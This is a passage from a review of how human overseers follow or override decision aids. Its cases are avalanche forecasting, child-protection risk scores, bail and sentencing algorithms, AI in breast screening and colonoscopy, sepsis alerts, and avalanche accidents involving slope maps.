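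Field observers are another possible check. Techel (2016) compared danger ratings from different observers in the same small Swiss regions. Hartl (2017) reports in *ISSW Part 2* that the ratings matched in about 80% of more than 1,000 cases, although some observers consistently rated the danger higher or lower than others.

Some of this agreement may come from the forecast itself. Hartl cites Rudi Mair of the Tyrolean avalanche warning service, who says observers there often lower their own rating only after the published level has dropped.

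If Mair is right, observers' ratings are a poor test of whether forecasters lower the danger level too late, because the observers are waiting for the forecasters.

### More data on a Norwegian road

*A Framework for the Quantitative Assessment of New Data Streams* (Haddad, 2023) tested whether better data reduces disagreement. The test site was Highway 15 in western Norway, which passes below two avalanche paths. The 20 participants were road forecasters, public forecasters and professional observers who knew the site.

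Participants assessed two cases from February 2023. In one, they had only traditional data, such as weather measurements, webcam pictures and field reports. In the other, they also had laser scans from a drone, which showed the snow surface and where snow had built up or disappeared. They ticked one or more boxes on a grid of avalanche size and likelihood. Each box corresponds to a road hazard level from 1 (normal attention) to 4 (extensive restrictions).

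| Case | Valid responses without and with scans | Most common hazard level | Boxes ticked per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a storm and blasting | 10 and 10 | Fell from 3 to 1 | 4.5 without scans, 4.6 with |
| After strong wind, northeast path | 10 and 7 | 1 in both groups | 3.6 without scans, 3.3 with |
| After strong wind, southwest path | 10 and 9 | 1 in both groups | 3.9 without scans, 3.0 with |

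In the first case, explosives had already released a large avalanche. The scans showed the result in detail, which probably explains why people who had them rated the hazard lower. Their ratings also varied less, with the middle half running from level 1 to 2, compared with 1 to 3 for the group without scans.

On the southwest path, the scans had the opposite effect. They showed a small recent avalanche, and the share of ticks above level 1 rose from 5% to 26%.

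Haddad treats fewer ticks as a sign of less uncertainty, but the number of ticks per person didn't fall in the first case. In the second case, one person may account for part of the drop, because on each path the group without scans gave exactly one tick to each of the four largest avalanche sizes. The statistical tests also appear to treat every tick as a separate judgment. The first case has 91 ticks from only 20 people, so its p-value of less than 0.001 for the change in hazard level overstates the evidence.

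Less uncertainty isn't always an improvement. In the first case, 22% of the ticks from people without scans were for a persistent weak layer, while nobody with scans chose that problem. Both groups had the same report of a buried crust. The scans may have given people good reason to dismiss the report, or the vivid pictures of the surface may have distracted them from a layer that no surface scan could show.

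Norwegian road forecasters also produced ten usable pairs of real-time forecasts that winter, one with drone data and one without. The two forecasters gave the same hazard level in six pairs, five of them at level 1. In the other four, the forecaster with drone data always gave the higher level. If the direction of the difference were random, all four differences would be in the same direction one time in eight.

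The drone data may not have caused this difference. The two forecasts in each pair were made by different people, and only the one with traditional data was writing a forecast for actual use. On 17 February, the forecaster with drone data had assumed the worst case, an avalanche that broke down into a deeper weak layer. After a discussion, the two agreed on the lower level.

With more data, people were less cautious after the blasting, slightly more cautious about the southwest path, and more cautious in the real-time forecasts. They seem to have responded to what the scans showed rather than becoming bolder or more careful in general. Nobody established the right hazard level for those days, so the lower rating after the blasting could have been a correction or a mistake.

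### Reading ambiguous reports

Forecasters at Avalanche Canada work in an office and depend heavily on reports from ski resorts, helicopter-skiing companies and transport operations. Nowak, Bartram and Haegeli (2020), in *Designing for Ambiguity*, developed tools to display this information and interviewed eight forecasters about them.

An observer can report an exact number of avalanches or use a category such as "several", which officially means two to nine. A forecaster may take "several" to mean that the observer was unsure of the count, that avalanches were frequent for the terrain in view, or that the observer grouped different avalanches to save time. Knowing who sent the report and how they work helps the forecaster decide which meaning was intended.

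Converting every category into a number would make the data easier to add up but remove this clue. One forecaster said a single number for all avalanche activity seemed "full of flaws and limitations". The researchers therefore showed each report as its own circle. Seven of the eight forecasters had helped to design the tools, so their approval is weak evidence that the tools improve forecasts.

The forecasters' account of how they read reports is more informative. It describes knowledge that a model working from numbers would lack and that could justify an override. But this knowledge can also mislead. When the forecasters discussed the prototype, they discovered that they interpreted some of the same data differently.

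Trust in weather forecasts varies too. Hordowick (2022), in *Understanding Avalanche Problem Assessments*, interviewed 22 experienced public forecasters in Canada. Those in the Columbia Mountains trusted predicted snowfall more than predicted wind. Those in the Rocky Mountains had less confidence in predicted snowfall and relied more on weather stations and field observations before warning about slabs of new snow. Their lower confidence is sensible if the weather forecasts are less accurate in the Rockies, but the interviews can't establish whether they are.

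In work from 2007 that Haddad reviews, expert weather forecasters said they used rules of thumb for severe weather warnings when they had little time and incomplete information. Those accounts predate today's AI weather models, so they don't show when forecasters trust such models.

### Why warnings stay in place

Hordowick asked forecasters when they add or remove an "avalanche problem", the part of a Canadian forecast that names a type of danger. Forecasters found removing problems harder than adding them. On average, 17% of the considerations they mentioned concerned communication, uncertainty or the forecasting system rather than physical conditions.

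Forecasters differed most over when to stop warning about slabs above deep, persistent weak layers. Some would drop the warning after 24 hours without an avalanche, while others would keep it for the rest of the season. This was partly a matter of style, since some preferred to drop the warning when the problem was dormant and bring it back if necessary.

Forecasters also described ways to avoid "getting burnt". If they suspected that a weakness in new snow would last, they might first list it as a storm problem and wait for more information. Some said they would feel personally responsible if they removed a warning and an accident followed. Some linked this feeling to accidents or deaths on days when they had issued the forecast.

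Some of this caution is reasonable. Forecasters said they were slower to remove problems that could have worse consequences, as the cost-loss rule recommends. But fear of feeling responsible can lower the threshold too far. A forecaster may have both motives, and an interview can't measure how much each contributes.

Other pressures discourage caution. Several forecasters worried that people would start ignoring repeated warnings. One forecaster who wanted to stay credible with skilled local skiers was more willing to add and remove problems, while another who wrote for visitors tended to keep them.

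The forecasting system itself also affects which problems forecasters list. Some would list a minor problem if there were no others, because an empty list might suggest nothing to worry about. Where software limited text length, listing an extra problem gave them more room to explain. A researcher who measured caution by counting listed problems would therefore include some that forecasters had added to gain space.

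In *Avalanche Experts' Judgment and Decision Making*, Adams (2005) asked 37 Canadian professionals about their most significant avalanche decision. One had called off an extreme skiing event after a deep slab released on one of the slopes. He said he was "ultimately paid to say NO" and that saying no had never been the wrong decision.

The avalanche supports his decision that day, but cancelling an event usually removes the chance to learn whether anyone would have been hurt. A forecaster could therefore truthfully say they had never seen a refusal proved wrong, whether they were sensible or over-cautious.

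### Local commissions and road crews

Local avalanche commissions advise on closing roads and ski runs and on evacuating buildings. St. Clair, Haegeli and colleagues estimate in *Differentiating Contexts Across European Avalanche Commissions to Support Future Development* that Tyrol has about 250 commissions with 1,200 to 1,400 members, and Switzerland about 70 with 200 members. They describe an industry under pressure to keep delays short, where the amount of new data can overwhelm people.

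For *Local Conditions and the Quality of Expert Networks*, Renner and Lieb (2016) conducted 12 interviews about two Austrian commissions. At Nordkette, a ski area above Innsbruck, at least three members meet every day in winter. They would rather close the area than open it with a disagreement unresolved. One member said that a good argument from any of them was reason enough to keep a run closed.

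Such a rule can make a group more cautious than its members. Suppose each of three members independently objects on 10% of safe days and 80% of dangerous ones. If one objection is enough, the group closes the run on 27% of safe days and 99% of dangerous ones. A majority vote would close it on 3% of safe days and 90% of dangerous ones. If closing the run loses 1 unit and leaving it open on a dangerous day loses 50, the one-objection rule is better only if more than about 5% of days are dangerous.

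The commission at Planneralm, in Styria, works differently. Twelve avalanche paths threaten the only access road. Only two of the commission's eight official members meet regularly, and the chairman usually decides, often without discussion. He no longer receives snow profiles from mountain guides and said he pictures the layers in his head. Deciding this way is fast, but others have few chances to correct him.

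Members at Nordkette had much better data but still called the final decision a matter of "gut feeling". Their software records what information they used and what they decided. Renner and Lieb point out that a transparent process can protect members after misjudgments, which have led to charges in the past. Some decision-makers also own tourist businesses, so they face financial pressure in the other direction.

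Haddad's notes from interviews with American road and railway forecasters describe similar tensions. John Stimberis, who forecasts for a highway in Washington State, leans towards closing the road or using explosives when he is uncertain. Matt McKee of the Alaska Railroad feels some pressure to keep trains moving but would rather stop a train than let an avalanche hit it.

Forecasters at Alaska's transport department mentioned liability and the many people who depend on the road, some for medical appointments. They had no formal review of decisions but talked them over as a team. One benefit they saw in good snowfall measurements was being able to defend a decision, such as closing the road.

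### Confidence after a bad outcome

No known study measures whether avalanche forecasters lose confidence after mixed results. In Hordowick's interviews, which come closest, some forecasters thought past accidents might have made them more cautious, while long-serving forecasters said experience helped them remove avalanche problems more readily and confidently.

Greater caution after a death doesn't necessarily mean lower self-confidence. A forecaster may trust their reading of the snow as much as before but fear another death more. Interviews with experienced staff could also miss the people most affected, because a forecaster whose confidence collapsed may have left the job. It is therefore unknown whether forecasters react like the chess players who blamed themselves for an AI's mistakes.

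### What users do with stated uncertainty

Forecasters can also tell the public how unsure they are. *Caution* (2025), an article in the mountaineering magazine *bergundsteigen*, reports a survey of 1,313 people who used avalanche forecasts. Each person read one ordinary forecast and three that described sources of uncertainty, such as the timing of a storm or a lack of observations.

People who perceived more uncertainty made more cautious choices about entering avalanche terrain. They found the forecast less useful, although the added information about uncertainty didn't make it harder to understand. Seventy percent said such information would increase their trust in the warning service, and 5% said it would reduce their trust. These answers were about imaginary trips, so they don't show what people would do on real ones.

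Readers also had trouble combining several sources of uncertainty. Their estimates of uncertainty stopped rising after two sources unless the forecast stated the overall amount.

Extra caution is reasonable for a skier who can choose a gentler slope and lose little by it. Whether it is reasonable for a road official depends on what the uncertainty means. If the probability of harm could be anywhere from 1% to 3% and averages 2%, the cost-loss rule leads to the same decision as if the probability were known to be exactly 2%, unless waiting would bring better information.

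## Records and trials in medicine, child protection and courts

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave child-protection staff false risk scores about real families, and researchers later worked out how often the staff had followed them. No ethics committee would have allowed this as an experiment. Similar evidence about courts and hospitals comes from changes in the law, before-and-after comparisons and a few randomised trials. These studies cover real decisions, but it is often hard to tell which decisions were right.

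### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Hotline screeners there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. The tool uses county records, such as past welfare cases and criminal justice data, to estimate each child's risk of placement outside the home and of another call to the hotline. The screener sees one score from 1 to 20, based on the highest estimate for any child in the family. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", but the screener can still decline it if a supervisor agrees.

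*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could treat past events as if they hadn't happened. The researchers therefore had two scores for each case, the one the screener saw and a corrected one.

This created a natural experiment. Two families might both have a displayed score of 13, but corrected scores of 13 and 19. If screeners followed only the displayed score, they would investigate both kinds of family equally often.

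The table covers calls from August 2016 to December 2017. It leaves out cases where screeners had no choice, such as allegations the law requires the county to investigate.

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown in error | 57% |

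When screeners saw a middling score, they were about twice as likely to investigate the family if the true score was higher. They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels, compared with 34% of all "mandatory" labels, so they still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

Following a wrong label was not always a mistake, because a label counted as wrong if the corrected placement score was below 18, and a family with a score of 16 may still need a visit. Overriding the label also took more effort, because the screener needed a supervisor's approval.

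The screeners could work around the fault without noticing it, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. A screener who hears an alarming account and finds a long history of neglect has good reason to investigate, whatever the score. The screeners had also learned to read these records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who start the job with the tool in place would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

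There is some evidence that the screeners chose well. Among investigated families whose displayed score was 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they never visited.

After the tool was introduced, screeners investigated 71% of families with a corrected placement score of 18 or more, up from 58%. The increase looks like an effect of the "mandatory" label, but screeners investigated these families at about the same rate even when the fault had lowered the score on the screen by more than 12 points, which would have removed the label. Large errors were uncommon, so chance may have hidden a difference in rates.

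The corrected scores differ from the shown scores partly because records change as a case develops, for example when staff identify a different person as the perpetrator. A corrected score may therefore reflect information that nobody had at the time of the call, which would make the screeners look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the fault.

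### Later studies of the same tool

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions with a rule of investigating every child the tool rated high risk. The rule would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. The screeners, who could see the scores, investigated 50.2% and 43.1%. Their overrides reduced the gap from about 18 percentage points to about seven.

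The rule would have investigated 58% of all children, considerably more than the screeners did. A stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap.

It is less clear whether the screeners were more accurate. In the group's original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. The county then supplied data that corrected errors in how it identified children and excluded more cases in which screeners had no real choice. With these data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

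"Accurate" here means that the decision matched the outcomes the tool predicts, such as placement in foster care. That measure favours inaction, because an investigation that never happens cannot lead to a placement. The researchers compare using it to judging a player on a game they are not playing, because screeners also have other aims, such as deciding whether the allegation in the call justifies a visit.

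*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes interviews in which Allegheny's screeners said they had received very little information about how the tool worked. They thought it was unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and they made a game of working out together what affected the score. Their distrust may have helped protect families from the faulty scores, but it could equally have led them to reject correct ones.

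### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies cannot show whether children were safer with the tool than without it. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tested this with a similar tool in a large Colorado county. They randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to two groups, and staff could see the score for only one of them. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided whether to investigate.

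Harm could be measured from hospital records for all the children, whether or not anyone had investigated their family. Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046).

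The teams investigated about the same share of families as before and were hardly more likely to investigate those with high scores, so they did not achieve this by following the score. The tool summarises a family's history but does not use the current allegation. Notes from the discussions suggest that the summary gave the teams more time to consider what had changed in the family and whether the new allegation fitted the pattern. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently, so another investigation might have added little.

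For 11% of the children in the group with scores, the team tried to see the score but a technical problem prevented it. These children provide a useful check, and they did no better than the group without scores. However, the tool had no detectable effect on repeat reports or removals from home, and the trial was too small to rule out even fairly large effects on removals.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. They calculated this rather than testing it in the trial, because the county could not legally let the tool decide by itself. The trial supports using people and the tool together, but it cannot show how well people catch the tool's errors because it had no set of scores known to be wrong.

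### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A decision aid can inform overseers, and it can protect them from blame if they follow it. These effects are difficult to separate because most aids provide an estimate and a recommendation together, but Kentucky introduced the estimate and the recommendation at different times.

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. The version in use from March 2011 was a checklist that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for factors such as a previous failure to appear in court. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge then decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to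 leave jail.

In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring did not change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) finds that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, after the recommendation was introduced. The share did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges could already learn the risk level, so Albright reasons that the recommendation should have changed nothing if it only gave them information.

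Judges still overrode the law's advice in roughly half of the cases where it recommended against money bail, choosing the stricter option. Before the law, they had released only about a third of all defendants without money bail, while the law recommended doing so for 90%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the change could therefore come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time. Albright addresses this in two ways.

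The first uses the cut-offs in the score. Between 5 and 6 points, the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap in lenient decisions between defendants on either side of this cut-off was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Between 13 and 14 points, the label changes and the recommendation stops. The gap there grew from 6.5 to 12.7 percentage points. After allowing for judges who were new to the labels, Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points of this gap to the recommendation. This is a 30% to 40% increase over the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who received lenient bail.

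Albright also looks at people accused of minor offences who scored zero. Judges can see that these people are low risk with little need for a label, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature advised release. Albright also mentions reports of New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

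The study separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the information in the score very well. It is less able to show whether the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame or in some other way. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The current summary of Albright's paper says more broadly that recommendations make certain decisions easier or harder, which would cover all of these explanations.

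*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers another sign that blame affects whether people follow an aid. Just before a competitive election, judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The defendants' rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed, so public scrutiny seems to have made the judges follow the aid more often without making the public much safer.

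A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on the number of people in jail. This is compatible with Albright's result, because some defendants who avoided money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. The brief also found that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

### Risk scores in Virginia sentencing

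In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The state aimed to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, a box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment. The judge could ignore the recommendation and give the normal sentence without explaining why, because either sentence counted as following the sentencing guidelines.

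*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail or prison with those who scored just above it. The two groups were otherwise almost identical. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all defendants recommended for an alternative received one.

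Judges also consistently deviated from the score by being lenient to young defendants. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so it raises the risk score, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by four percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

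These overrides reduced the score's potential benefit to public safety, and Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable fall in reoffending. But the overrides were not necessarily errors, because a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that prison would be unjust. A study that compares judges only by reoffending would count that leniency as a failure to predict.

Other overrides are harder to defend. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants with high scores than with Black defendants with the same scores. The researchers found no such increase in disparities across the state as a whole.

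Most cases ended in a guilty plea, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence with the score already available. The judges' overrides were therefore partly the prosecutors' decisions.

In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether Virginia's judges used the score badly depends largely on how one weighs these two results.

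Virginia's separate score for sex offenders may be a more surprising example of protection from blame. A high score raised the maximum recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, while a low score left it unchanged. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports that sentences for sexual assault rose but those for rape fell.

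One explanation is that a low score protected judges politically, because they could cite it as a second opinion if their decision was criticised. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. The scores may also have convinced judges that some offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this explanation less satisfying because the tool only ranks offenders and gives no probability of reoffending. But unlike Albright, they had no period in which judges received the same information without the recommendation, so they could not test the two explanations separately.

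Judges can also receive wrong recommendations because of arithmetic mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of such mistakes in recommended sentences in Maryland. Judges tended to accept a mistakenly low recommendation for a violent offence but to discount one that was too high. The screeners in Allegheny did the opposite, correcting low scores more than high ones. Overseers may resist errors in one direction better than in the other, and the direction seems to depend on the job.

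### How often judges' overrides help

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied bail decisions in which judges overrode an algorithm. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random ones.

The judges' poor results are harder to explain by a difference in aims here than in Virginia. Bail is meant to ensure that defendants return to court and do not endanger the public, which is close to what the algorithm predicts. Still, one in ten judges did at least as well as the algorithm.

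This is much less encouraging than the results from child protection. The difference may be partly due to what the overseers knew. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and Colorado's teams had the current allegation, and the tools used neither. Judges also have information that an algorithm lacks, but it may not help predict behaviour. For example, a defendant's manner in court could strongly affect a judge's confidence without helping much to predict whether the defendant will return.

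### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as in standard screening. In the other group, an AI system first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

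The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Sánchez gives the main figures from the trial's reports:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

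Radiologists with AI found more cancers without more false alarms, and they did 44% fewer readings. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the result makes a serious increase in missed cancers unlikely. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

These results are compatible with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. The trial measured how well radiologists and the AI worked together overall. A radiologist could miss nearly every cancer the AI missed and still do better overall if the AI pointed out enough cancers the radiologist would otherwise have overlooked.

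Two imaginary screening programmes with 1,000 cancers each illustrate this:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI flags | 800 | 700 |
| Flagged cancers that radiologists act on | 790 | 685 |
| Cancers the AI misses and radiologists find | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Total found | 805 | 805 |

Both programmes detect 80.5% of cancers, the same as in the trial. Radiologists in programme A almost always miss the cancers that the AI misses, while those in programme B catch the AI's errors far more often. If the AI got worse, for example after a change of X-ray equipment, programme A's detection rate would fall much further than programme B's.

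When the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the image instead of two, and seeing the score may make that radiologist less careful. To measure how often radiologists catch these errors, a screening service could ask some of them to record a judgment before they see the AI's score, then follow up the women whose cancers the AI had missed.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

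An aid that works well could still weaken its users' skills. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that points out adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers studied how well the doctors did on the colonoscopies they still performed without it.

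Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after statistical adjustment for other factors.

Lost skill is only one possible cause. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. The patients might have been healthier, or the season might have mattered. If staff tended to use the AI for higher-risk patients, those examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced the AI would have helped rule out some of these explanations.

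Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for its prompts and searched less actively without them, rather than lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget a skill that took years to learn. A missed adenoma would matter just as much to the patient either way, but a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, perhaps with regular practice without the AI.

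There is better evidence that such systems help while they are switched on. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another with 1,058, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The extra adenomas in the first trial were mostly small, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer. A hospital that uses AI for every examination could gain overall even if its doctors became worse at working without it, but it would have trouble when the system failed.

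Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found no other direct study of how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it, so the Polish result is still an early warning from one country. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have both groups work without it for several months.

### Alerts that are usually wrong

Clinicians also ignore aids, particularly those that interrupt them often. It is tempting to call this algorithm aversion, but some alerts deserve little attention.

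The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone tested it independently. Sánchez describes a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

The main problem is how little information the alert adds, rather than the false alarms. A 12% chance of sepsis easily justifies a quick check of the patient if the check takes little effort and a missed case can be fatal. But the evaluation's figures imply that about 7% of stays involved sepsis. An alert raised that probability to 12%, and the absence of one lowered it only to about 5%. In signal detection terms, the model's d′ was about 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for the intensive-care physicians who judged an AI's doses in the simulation by Festor and colleagues.

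A nurse who has just examined the patient may already know more than the alert shows, and can then sensibly dismiss it. But someone who learns to dismiss alerts without looking will also dismiss the one in eight that is right, and might keep doing so with a better system. Individual clinicians have difficulty telling a poor system from a good one because they see its alerts one patient at a time.

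Doctors sometimes fail to act even when the aid is always right. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency doctors in Turkey 20 chest X-rays online, half of them with a collapsed lung. In the subtle cases, the doctors initially called the lung normal 339 times. In 128 of those times (38%), they did not order a CT scan even after the AI marked the problem.

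Some of those 128 apparent dismissals may have come from doctors who believed the AI and would have gone straight to treatment, since the survey asked whether they would order a scan. About 30% of all the answers were also hard to interpret, such as when a doctor said there was a collapsed lung but then said the AI had made a scan unnecessary. Because the AI made no mistakes on these images, the study cannot show whether the doctors who resisted its advice would have been better at catching its errors. It also does not test what happens after weeks of frequent false alarms.

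A high dismissal rate therefore means little by itself. A hospital also needs to know how often the dismissed alerts were right, whether the clinician already knew about the problem, and what happened to the patients afterward.

### Outcomes seen for only one decision

One-sided feedback is a problem for researchers too, because it limits which outcomes they can see.

| Decision | What usually becomes visible | What stays hidden |
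|---|---|---|
| Investigate a family | Whether the family needs services | Whether the child would have come to harm without a visit |
| Do not investigate | Serious harm that someone reports | Abuse that nobody notices |
| Release a defendant | A new arrest or a missed court date | Crimes that the police do not detect |
| Detain a defendant | Nothing about the risk | Whether the defendant would have behaved well |
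| Recall a woman after screening | Whether she has cancer | Whether the cancer would ever have harmed her |
| Do not recall her | A cancer that appears later | A cancer that has not yet caused symptoms |

Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them (15%) commit misconduct before trial. An algorithm would have released the same 600 and another 100 whom the judge detained. If the judge detained those 100 for poor reasons, perhaps 15 of them would have committed misconduct if released. If the judge knew something the algorithm did not, such as a threat against a witness, the number could have been 40. The court's records would be the same in both cases because the 100 were never released.

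A judge may have had good reasons for detaining the extra 100, so it could be unfair to assume that they would have behaved like the 600. But if we assume that they were all dangerous, every detention will look justified.

Comparing judges in the same court can partly solve this problem. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The stricter judge releases 600, of whom 90 commit misconduct, and the more lenient judge releases 700, of whom 120 do. If the lenient judge released the same kinds of people as the stricter one plus 100 more, 30 of those extra 100 committed misconduct, a rate of 30%. Researchers can then ask whether detaining such people was worthwhile.

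The calculation depends on both judges ranking defendants in much the same way. If one worries mainly about drug offences and the other about violence, they will release different kinds of defendants as well as different numbers. The comparison also provides no information about defendants whom every judge detains, for whom a wrong recommendation to release could be most dangerous.

Randomised trials avoid much of this difficulty if they follow everyone. Grimon and Mills could compare injuries in the two groups without knowing which individual decisions were right, because hospital records also covered families nobody had visited. The Swedish trial similarly counted cancers that appeared after a woman received a clear result. Both trials can show that an arrangement works better on average, but not whether a particular override was a mistake.

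Avalanche services could adapt the comparison between judges by comparing similar roads whose officials differ in how readily they close them. On days when only one road is closed, what happens to traffic on the open one would give some idea of the danger to drivers. However, serious accidents are so rare that the services might need decades of records to learn much.

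## Accidents, prosecutions and legal duties

Serious avalanche accidents are rare, but investigators often reconstruct them in detail. They can establish what a group knew and did. It is harder to establish which mistake led to a death, and harder still to decide whom to hold responsible.

### Two routes planned with digital maps

On 5 January 2019, an avalanche killed a student on a Silverton Avalanche School course in Colorado. The instructor and five students had spent the previous evening planning a route to avoid avalanche terrain. According to the magazine Outside, they used CalTopo, a mapping program that shades slopes by steepness, and the route was in an area that earlier staff had avoided because it was steep.

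The shading suggested that they could descend on slopes no steeper than 29 degrees. The Colorado Avalanche Information Center's *Accident Report* records measurements of 32 to 34 degrees on the slope. It says the difference of a few degrees may have been very important because the snow contained a persistent weak layer.

The error was not unusual. Research cited by the investigators found typical errors of about 4 degrees either way on maps that divide the ground into 10-metre squares, so a slope shown as 29 degrees could easily be 33. The group did not measure the slope on arrival. Without measuring, a skier would need to choose slopes shown as 26 degrees or less to be fairly sure of staying below 30.

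The investigators also found mistakes unrelated to the map. The danger level had just dropped to 2 after ten days at 3. A member of the school's staff told the group the new level and the main avalanche problem, but they didn't read or discuss that day's forecast summary, which warned that people could trigger avalanches from adjacent slopes or from a distance.

All six skiers were on the slope when it broke, although skiers should normally cross such slopes one at a time. A crack then spread to a neighbouring slope and released a second avalanche, which ran over the place where the first had carried the student.

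The Durango Herald listed three critical factors from the investigation: the group travelled together, misjudged the danger for the terrain and did not allow for avalanches on adjacent slopes. The list omits the map error, which may have contributed to the second factor. With a more accurate map, the group might have chosen the other descent in their plan, which was to go back down the way they had come. Skiing one at a time would have exposed fewer people, but might not have saved the student if he had triggered the avalanche alone.

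In Wyoming on 4 January 2025, four friends lost their way to a gentle ski slope and used mapping apps to find another route, which appeared to avoid steep ground. As they crossed a gully, the snow collapsed, and the crack ran 350 feet uphill to a slope of 38 to 40 degrees. The avalanche killed one skier and seriously injured another.

The Bridger-Teton Avalanche Center's *Radio Tower Peak Avalanche Accident* (2025) explains that a map with 10-metre resolution may not show a 9-metre cliff. The group's map understated the steepness of the cliffs above them and of a small gully wall directly in their path. The investigators suggested this wall was "perhaps" the trigger point.

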